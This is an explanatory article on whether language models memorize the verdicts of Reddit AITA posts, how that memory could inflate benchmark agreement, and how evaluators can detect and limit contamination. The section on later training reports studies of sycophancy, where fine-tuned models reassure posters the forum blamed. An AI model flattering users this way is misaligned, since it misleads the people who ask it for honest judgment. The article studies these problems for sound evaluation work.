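| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.3% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 17% | – |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 77.8% | 62% | 51% | 43% | 31% | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.8% | 62% | 51% | 43% | 31% | 14% |

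The column for a = 0.50 gives an upper limit on recall, assuming no model judges unfamiliar posts worse than a coin toss. This limit rules out near-complete recall but little else. Raising a from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers the estimate for o4-mini from 29% to almost nothing.

The 40% recall assumed for viral posts in the invented example is more plausible for some models than for others. At that rate, Claude and DeepSeek would need to agree with the forum on 66% of the posts they didn't remember, which is believable. o4-mini would need to agree on only about 54%, barely better than guessing. So 40% is probably too high for o4-mini, but these results can't show whether it is too high for Claude or DeepSeek.

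The estimates also depend on r, the rate at which recalled verdicts match the forum's. If r were only 0.80, with a still at 0.65, the estimate would rise from 17% to 34% for o4-mini and from 43% to 85% for Claude and DeepSeek. A model can have memorized many verdicts without scoring high if it often recalls them incorrectly or doesn't use them.

To narrow the range, a researcher would have to measure *a* by giving the same models the same prompt with comparable posts they could not have seen. Li and colleagues did not test such posts because they aimed to compare models with people and English with Chinese.

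### Whether later training overrides memory

A chatbot could have learned from pretraining data that readers blamed a poster and still clear the poster, because later training may have taught it to be agreeable. Low agreement with YTA verdicts therefore may not mean that the chatbot doesn't remember them.

The timing is consistent with an override. A model learns most of its facts about the world in pretraining, but in tests by Yang and colleagues, reassuring replies to YTA posts became much more common later, during supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had less effect. It raised sycophancy scores in only four of nine comparisons across three benchmarks and three model families, by an average of 4.2 points. An override is therefore more likely to come from the example conversations used in supervised fine-tuning than from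 training on people's preferences.

This evidence is indirect, however, because a model can reassure a poster and still answer YTA when asked for a verdict. The models were also small (3 billion to 8 billion parameters), and the researchers didn't check whether any remembered the posts.

In the formula, an override lowers r on YTA posts. Suppose a model recalls 40% of YTA verdicts and would match half of the rest without memory. If it nearly always uses what it recalls (r = 0.95), it agrees with the forum on 68% of YTA posts. If training it to be agreeable reduces r to 0.60, the rate falls to 54%. On NTA posts, memory and agreeableness lead to the same answer, so r stays high. This would produce low agreement on YTA posts and high agreement on NTA posts, as Li and colleagues found for four of their five models.

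The objection is therefore right that leniency can't prove a lack of memory. But it also weakens the case that memory inflates scores, because a remembered verdict can't inflate them unless the model uses it. If r falls to 0.50 in this example, it equals a, and recalled posts no longer raise the score.

A remembered verdict might distort test results later, if a different prompt brings it back. An instruction to be impartial, or to predict what Reddit users decided, could raise r without changing what the model has stored. An evaluator might then conclude that the prompt made the model more honest, when it only made the model more likely to repeat a remembered verdict.

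### Exposure without benefit

A model can train on a post without remembering its verdict, or remember the verdict without scoring higher on a test. In an early experiment, reported in *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured memory and higher scores separately. They trained BERT, a small language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from a sentiment test. The mixture included half of the test questions. They then trained the model on the task itself and compared its results on the included and excluded questions.

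They measured memorization by how much better the model filled in a hidden label for questions it had seen than for unseen ones, and exploitation by the difference in accuracy between the two groups on the actual task. With 200 copies of each example in a corpus of 60 million tokens, memorization reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. In another version, with 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorization was 15 points and exploitation was under 1, so the model had stored some of the answers but made almost no use of them.

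That result is a reason not to treat memorization as proof of an inflated score, but the numbers don't transfer to current models. BERT is tiny by today's standards, and the repetition was extreme. At the same rate of 200 copies per 60 million tokens, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would contain 50 million copies of each example.

Wei and colleagues used a more realistic setting. When they trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on three of their tests, which covered general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning and choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. If only the relative frequency mattered, one copy in 100 billion tokens would equal 150 copies in 15 trillion, far more than the 18 known retellings of the plane-seat story. But larger models need fewer copies,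 so a current model might still remember the story.

The benefit in those experiments often depended on the exact form of the question. Some WinoGrande sentences were in the training data as multiple-choice questions. When the model had to fill a gap in those sentences instead, its accuracy fell as the number of copies in the training data rose. A model trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, could not answer the original versions. Yet in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, models trained on paraphrased biographies could recall personal details when asked in new ways. A distinctive AITA story may be more like a biography than a routine quarrel is, so a model may be more likely to recall its verdict when the story is reworded.

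In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) studied accidental contamination. They searched the training data of seven models for text from 13 benchmarks, then subtracted each model's score on the clean questions from its score on the whole benchmark. If the clean questions are as hard as the rest, this difference equals A − a in the formula.

For the largest model, Llama 1 65B, the estimated gain was 18 points on the programming test HumanEval, 25 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and at least 10 on three other benchmarks. Even text that occurred only once in the training data could affect scores. But no model gained measurably on Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, or on COPA, a test of cause and effect, although up to about half of the questions overlapped with the training data.

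Social IQa is the closest of these benchmarks to AITA, but its result is only mildly reassuring. An overlap could be as short as eight tokens, so the models may have seen a common phrase rather than the answer. A viral post, by contrast, can appear online in full, with readers' reactions on the same page. The gains on the other benchmarks are uncertain because Singh and colleagues could not rule out that the contaminated questions were easier. Larger models gained more from contamination in about half of the combinations of model family and benchmark. On some easy tests they gained less because they already did well.

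Even when researchers reword test questions, it is hard to tell how much remembering the originals helped a model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) identified 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, and found that superficial rewording lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. If lost memories of the contaminated questions explained the whole drop, accuracy on those questions must have fallen by about 51 points, to below 50%. More likely, the search missed some contaminated questions, or the new wording also made questions harder for other reasons. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, where small differences in wording can matter a great deal.

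### Older and newer discussions

If models benefit from having read a discussion in training, they should do better on old threads than on new ones. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) checked this while testing how well models understand long online discussions. Contributors wrote 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete threads, such as where an argument changed direction or how replies divided over a proposal. The paper compared 18 models' results on Stack Exchange threads from 2008 to 2018 with their results on Hacker News threads from early 2026.

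Average accuracy was 43.6% on the old threads and 44.9% on the new ones. Three of the four groups of models did slightly better on the new threads, while the fourth, made up of four strong open models, scored 2.1 points higher on the old ones. The models had no systematic advantage on the old threads.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Stack Exchange threads have many direct answers to one question, while Hacker News threads have long chains of replies, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden an effect of memory. The researchers left Reddit out because their Reddit threads came from both periods. The benchmark also contains no AITA posts. The researchers say the comparison can't entirely rule out contamination.

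The most important difference between LongSocialBench and AITA is that LongSocialBench's contributors wrote new questions and rejected any whose answers they could find elsewhere on the web. A model could have memorized an entire Stack Exchange thread without ever seeing the answer to a question about it. An AITA verdict, by contrast, has been public since the day after the post went up. The benchmark is therefore evidence that familiarity with a thread does little to help a model interpret it, but not evidence that models fail to recall published verdicts.

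### The missing test of AITA scores

No published study appears to have tested whether models recall the verdicts of high-scoring AITA posts better than those of low-scoring ones. The closest evidence comes from work on books, such as *Speak, Memory*, which found that GPT-4 remembered popular novels better. Nobody seems to have measured m for any set of AITA posts.

To reduce the risk that models would remember the verdicts, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each AITA dilemma without the forum's language and structure before testing. They then asked the same model three times whether the new version seemed to come from AITA, and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified. The final set had 1,618 dilemmas.

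This precaution did not measure recall, because a model can recognise an AITA post by its style without having seen that story, or remember a story without connecting it to the forum. The high rejection rate shows how recognisable the genre is, even after rewriting, but not how many verdicts the model knew.

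## How to detect remembered posts and build a fairer sample

An evaluator can check individual posts for signs that a model has seen them, or compare the model's scores on groups of posts that it is more and less likely to remember. Checking individual posts takes little effort and can identify items to remove, but it misses some kinds of memory. Comparing groups requires far more posts and can't identify the remembered ones, but it measures how much memory affects the score.

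### Searching for copies

The simplest check is to look for copies of a post online. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) looked for copies of questions from six multiple-choice tests. They combined each question with its correct answer, searched Bing for pages that contained the result, and looked up those pages in Common Crawl's index. They counted a question as contaminated if a page scored above 0.75 on METEOR, a measure of word overlap that tolerates small insertions and changed word endings. The share of contaminated questions ranged from 1.1% for WinoGrande, whose questions were written from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

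Li, Guerin and Lin also separated pages that had only the question from pages that included the answer. An evaluator could do the same for AITA. They could search for a few distinctive sentences from a post, open the matching pages and record whether each one includes readers' verdict on the poster. Many of the plane-seat articles would count as copies without a clear verdict.

Finding a copy doesn't prove that it raised a score. In the same study, models scored up to 14% higher on contaminated questions than on clean ones in C-Eval and up to 7% higher in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but showed very little gain in MMLU.

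If a training corpus is public, an evaluator can search it directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, indexed 46 terabytes of text, including The Pile and three Common Crawl collections from January to March 2025. Their web page lets anyone count a phrase in this text or retrieve the documents that contain it. To check a test item, they cut it into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculate:

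η = number of strings that occur in the corpus / total number of strings

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

The strings must match exactly, so this method misses rewritten copies. The longest passage that the invented bicycle post shares with its news rewrite, "sanded it down and painted it yellow", has only 36 characters. If the corpus contained the rewrite but not the original, η would be zero and the post would count as clean, even though the rewrite includes both the story and the verdict. Light editing matters less because changing one word breaks only about ten strings. A copy of a 400-word post would need about eight well-spaced changes to bring η below 80%.

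For most commercial models, a match shows only that the text was available to the developer. When a model's training data is open, researchers can check directly whether it includes the text. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, gives Olmo 3 as an example of such a model.

### Asking for the continuation

Another check is to give the model the first half of a post and compare what it writes next with the actual second half. This needs only the model's output, so it also works on commercial models.

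In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) compared several checks for leaked questions in a controlled experiment. They chose 600 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, trained the model on 300 of them for ten rounds, and tested how well each check identified those 300. They scored the checks with F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that had leaked with the share of leaked questions that were flagged.

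Detecting exposure by asking a model to reproduce the answer options scored between 82 and 100, depending on the model and test. Asking it to answer after seeing only the last seven words of the question scored between 51 and 71, which is poor because flagging every question would have scored 67. Reproducing text is therefore much stronger evidence of exposure than answering correctly from a fragment. But these results followed ten rounds of training, which is heavy exposure, and they may be worse for a post with only a few copies online.

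A continuation check can also miss memory that affects scores. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. Among older problems, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on the code-hosting site GitHub, which suggests that it had learned from copies. But its ability to reproduce a problem's title was unrelated to the number of copies. A model could similarly remember that readers blamed the man with the bicycle without being able to continue his post.

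The evaluator should run the check on the exact model version under test. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), training on test questions gave models an advantage that faded as pretraining continued on other text. The advantage returned after further training on the task, exceeding 2% in all but one case. A clean result for a base model therefore doesn't rule out contamination in the chatbot built from it.

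### Asking for the verdict from the title

The most direct way to check whether a model remembers a verdict is to give it only the post's title and ask how the forum judged the poster. But titles contain clues. A model that doesn't remember the post could still guess that "AITA for repainting my flatmate's bicycle?" received YTA, because people shouldn't repaint other people's property. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of social norms, uses about 30,000 AITA titles, without the posts, as descriptions of situations. One of them, "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", hints at a verdict.

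In a biomedical study, a model guessed many findings correctly from short descriptions. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings but correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that showed an effect.

A title check therefore needs a baseline from posts that can't be in the model's training data. If a model gives the right verdict for 74% of old popular titles and 69% of new popular titles, only the five-point difference is possible evidence of memory. The two sets should also have the same mix of verdicts. Otherwise, a model that usually answers NTA will do better on whichever set has more NTA posts.

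The check can also miss a remembered verdict. News sites write their own headlines, so a model that learned a story from the coverage may not connect it with the original title. A one-sentence summary might work better, but it would also contain more clues to the verdict.

### Comparing four groups of posts

Suppose a model agrees with the forum on 82% of popular posts from before its cutoff and 67% of obscure posts from the same period. Memory could explain the 15-point gap, but so could the clearer verdicts and larger share of NTA that popular posts tend to have. To separate these explanations, the evaluator also tests the model on popular and obscure posts from after the cutoff. If agreement is still 5 points higher on the popular posts, memory probably accounts for only 10 of the original 15.

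The estimate is:

D = (popular before − obscure before) − (popular after − obscure after)

The table shows why the subtraction works:

| Group | Agreement | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, before cutoff | 82% | a + g + t + Mₚ |
| Obscure, before cutoff | 67% | a + t + Mₒ |
| Popular, after cutoff | 71% | a + g |
| Obscure, after cutoff | 66% | a |

- a is the agreement rate on new obscure posts.
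- g is the number of points that popular posts gain because they are easier.
- t is any general difference in difficulty between old and new posts.
- Mₚ and Mₒ are the points that memory adds on popular and obscure posts.

The gap before the cutoff is g + Mₚ − Mₒ, because t, the general difference between old and new posts, cancels out within it. The gap after the cutoff is g. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves D = Mₚ − Mₒ, which is 10 points here.

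D measures only the extra effect of memory on popular posts. If a model had trained on O'Brien's public file and learned obscure verdicts as well as popular ones, D could be close to zero despite heavy contamination. The results for obscure posts give a rough check. In the example, they are only 1 point higher before the cutoff than after it, so memory probably added little unless the old posts were also harder.

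Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to track memorization in the Pythia models during training. They found that memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models.

Roberts and colleagues made the comparison closest to the one needed for AITA. For Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub count raised the model's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%. For later problems, the odds did not rise with GitHub count. The method failed on another site, Project Euler, because neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any of the newer problems, which made it impossible to tell whether the popular ones were easier.

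*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) has a similar weakness. GPT-4o's success rate on Java programming tasks fell from 52.0% to 32.8% after its cutoff, but its rates in OCaml and Haskell, which have much less text online, stayed low and stable. Memory of Java solutions could explain this, but the low rates in the other two languages also had less room to fall. AITA agreement rates of 60% to 80% largely avoid this problem, though if popular posts are very easy, agreement could already be too high for memory to raise it much.

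### What the comparison assumes

The most important assumption is that, if the model remembered nothing, popular posts would be easier than obscure ones by the same amount in both periods. This could fail if Reddit changed its ranking and the front page began to favour more divisive stories. One way to test the assumption is to use a model with a much earlier cutoff, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Its stated cutoff is June 2024, so it should not remember posts from 2025 or late 2026. If its gap between popular and obscure posts still differs between those periods, the posts themselves have probably changed.

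The method also assumes that the cutoff separates posts the model could have seen from posts it couldn't. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested this by asking models 1,713 questions about news events and looking for sudden drops in their answers. The results often differed from developers' stated cutoffs:

- Claude Sonnet 4's answers worsened in February 2023 and again in December 2024. Anthropic gave a cutoff of January 2025.
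- The larger version of gpt-oss got much worse after September 2023, nearly a year before its stated cutoff. When asked, the model gave September 2021.
- Grok-4's results matched xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model itself gave November 2023.

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. The developer's stated date is better, but a model may have seen relatively little text from the months before it, partly because newer Common Crawl collections contain a lot of older text (*Dated Data*, 2024). Posts from shortly before the cutoff have also had little time to be copied. Both problems would weaken the effect of memory in the pre-cutoff groups, so posts in those groups should be at least several months older than the cutoff.

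Later training can cause the opposite problem, making D too small, if its data includes some of the "after" posts. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but its post-training data runs to May 2026. The evaluator should use the latest date the developer gives for any training data, and leave a margin after it.

Three practical rules keep the groups comparable:

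- Measure every post's score at the same age, for example 30 days after posting, and define popularity by rank within its month.
- Use the same kind of verdict throughout, either the bot's flair or the majority of comments.
- Turn off web search, which could let a model look up the answer to a new post.

### How many posts the comparison needs

A group of n posts with agreement rate p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. D combines four independent groups, so their variances add up. If agreement is about 65% in each group, p(1 − p) is 0.2275 and the standard error of D is:

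SE = √(4 × 0.2275/n) = √(0.91/n)

For an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The number of posts needed per group is therefore:

n = 2.8² × 0.91/D²

For an effect of 10 percentage points, this is 7.84 × 0.91/0.01, or about 713 posts per group. With 700 posts per group, the earlier example has a standard error of 3.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17 points, so the estimate is clearly above zero but not very precise. Running each post several times makes a model's answers more stable, but it is not a substitute for adding posts.

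Detecting a smaller effect takes many more posts. The table is based on the previous section's assumptions that a model matches 95% of recalled verdicts and 65% of the rest. A further assumption is that the model recalls no obscure posts.

| Share of popular verdicts recalled | Effect on agreement | Posts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 points | About 500 |
| 33% | 10 points | About 710 |
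| 20% | 6 points | About 2,000 |
| 10% | 3 points | About 7,900 |

A study with 700 posts per group could easily miss a model that recalls one in ten popular verdicts. A result that isn't statistically significant should therefore come with its confidence interval, which shows how large an effect the study could have missed.

New popular posts are the hardest to find. In early December 2026, an evaluator testing a model with a June 2026 cutoff could use posts from July to October, allowing 30 days for their scores to settle. At the bot's 2022–23 rate of about 2,100 verdicts a week, about 37,000 posts would have received verdicts in that time, about 370 of them in the top 1% by score.

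Including the top 2% would double that number but probably add many posts with few copies. In the earlier invented example, only the top 1% were viral, so widening the group would cut the expected effect from about 11 points to 6. The evaluator would then need more posts than the wider group provides. Keeping the strict definition and enlarging the other groups works better. With 370 new popular posts and about 1,040 posts in each of the other three groups, the study has the same power as one with 713 in every group.

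Studying sycophancy is harder because it requires posts whose authors the community blamed (YTA). If 16% of the new popular posts are YTA, there are only about 60 of them, too few for a useful separate estimate.

*ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, compared 15 models' scores on questions from before and after their cutoffs. Fourteen did at least as well on the later questions, which is evidence against widespread memorization. But GPT-5.4 had only three later questions, too few to conclude much about that model.

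### Using recent posts

Evaluators who want to avoid memorization rather than measure it can most simply use posts published after the model's training cutoff. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, which was a reasonable precaution for the models they tested (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B).

The same researchers used 3,272 posts from those months in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). They took the post IDs from a public archive before downloading the posts from Reddit, so Reddit's ranking is less likely to have shaped that collection. They then kept only the 1,000 posts that divided commenters most, which makes the final sample unusually difficult.

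Those dates no longer rule out that a model remembers the posts. Anthropic gives a June 2026 cutoff for all four of its current models. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, was trained on data up to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. The next table shows the cutoffs that Li, Karim and Gensbigler collected from developers, with the number of full months from each cutoff to the end of November 2026.

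| Model | Stated cutoff | Full months of newer posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 8 |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | 11 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | 14 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page confirms the April date. The dates for GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen are less certain because *Beyond Passing Tests* found no cutoffs stated by their developers in the sources it examined.

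Developers may also use "cutoff" to mean two different things. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". Both are June 2026, but if they differ, an evaluator should use the training date, because a popular post may be in the training data even if the model has little reliable knowledge of the month it was posted.

To compare all the models in the table on the same posts, an evaluator would have to use posts from July 2026 or later. Li, Karim and Gensbigler similarly limited their biomedical test to studies first published between July and September. Such a sample becomes outdated when developers release models with later cutoffs, so a lasting AITA test would need a regular supply of new posts.

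### Rewriting old posts

Rewriting lets an evaluator keep using older posts and can make their wording harder to recognise. Russo and colleagues started with 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, dates they describe as later than the cutoff of the GPT models they tested. They kept only the 7.2% of rewritten posts that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as AITA.

A model can recognise the forum without remembering the post, so a better test of recall would ask it how readers judged the poster, or for a detail that the rewrite leaves out. The evaluator would compare its answers with those for new posts.

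The 1,618 posts left after filtering may also not represent the forum, because posts that no longer look like AITA after rewriting may involve less typical conflicts. GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the posts and was one of the models tested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided that overlap by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite their posts and leaving it out of the evaluation.

Hiding a distinctive plot requires changing the facts. A paraphrase of the plane-seat story would still include a passenger who charged his neighbour $150. Replacing the money with a favour might make the story harder to recognise, but it could also change how readers judge him.

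A changed verdict after rewriting doesn't prove that the model had memorized the original, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results show. Surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, while changes in point of view altered 24.3%. Retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect, at 27.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 posts with all kinds of alterations and found that every one kept the core conflict, although the researchers note that a new point of view can affect how readers see a person's intentions.

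The change rate also depends on the original verdict. When a model first blamed the poster, changing the point of view altered its verdict in 42.3% of cases. A set with many YTA posts could therefore appear more memorized than a typical set only because those verdicts are less stable.

A fair test would rewrite old and new popular posts in the same way and compare how often the model's verdict changes. If it changes for 34% of the old posts and 24% of the new ones, the 10-point difference could be evidence of recall. Adding obscure posts from both periods would show whether the difference is specific to popular posts.

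In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) changed the task more. They had a model turn about 400,000 stories from AITA and four similar forums into dilemmas with two possible actions. They grouped a random 10,000 of these dilemmas into 200 clusters by topic and chose the most central story from each. New participants then said which action they would take. The selection of stories doesn't directly depend on popularity, and a model can't answer simply by repeating Reddit's verdict. But the test no longer measures agreement with AITA's community.

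### Sampling by score band

An evaluator can include viral posts without letting them dominate the result. The evaluator divides each month's posts into bands by score, draws the same number from each band and reports agreement for each band. To estimate agreement for the whole forum, the evaluator weights each band's result by its share of all posts.

| Score band | Share of forum's posts | Invented agreement rate |
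|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 50% | 66% |
| Next 40% | 40% | 67% |
| Next 9% | 9% | 70% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 80% |

The simple average of these four rates is about 71%, but the weighted average is 67%. The weighted average is the better estimate for a typical post, while the separate rates show how the model's results differ on the most popular posts. With 300 posts per band, each rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

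A higher rate in the top band doesn't prove memorization, because those posts may be easier. But reporting by band takes little work, and researchers can do it for some existing datasets. For example, O'Brien's file includes every post's score, so studies that reuse it could report results by band without collecting new posts.

Removing every post with a known copy is less useful as a general remedy. It would lower the risk that a model recalls the verdict, but it would also remove many of the strangest and most dramatic conflicts, leaving a poor sample for studying how models judge them.

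### What an evaluation should disclose

A report on an AITA evaluation should include:

- **Source and selection:** where the posts came from, their dates, any minimum score, comment count or length, and how many posts each rule removed.
- **Popularity:** the median score, the range, and the share of posts in the forum's top 1% for their month.
- **Verdicts:** whether the labels come from the bot's flair or from a count of comments, and the share of each verdict.
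- **Models:** the exact versions, their stated training cutoffs, any later training data, and whether the models could search the web.
- **Copies:** how the evaluator searched for them, and the share of posts with no copy found, a copy without the verdict, and a copy with it.
- **Results:** agreement for each score band and for posts before and after the cutoff, with confidence intervals and the number of posts in each group.
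- **Prompt and stability:** the full prompt, and how often each model changed its answer on a repeat run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found only 67.6% agreement between prompts that asked for the same verdict in different ways.
- **Rewriting:** the model that rewrote the posts, the instructions it received, and the results of any human check.

Publishing the list of posts lets others repeat the test, but a public file that pairs each story with its verdict can contaminate later models. Warning labels may not prevent this. BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests, has a marker in every file so that developers can exclude the files from training, but Roberts and colleagues note that it still ended up in GPT-4's training data. A safer option is to publish only the post IDs and the code that retrieves the text and verdicts.
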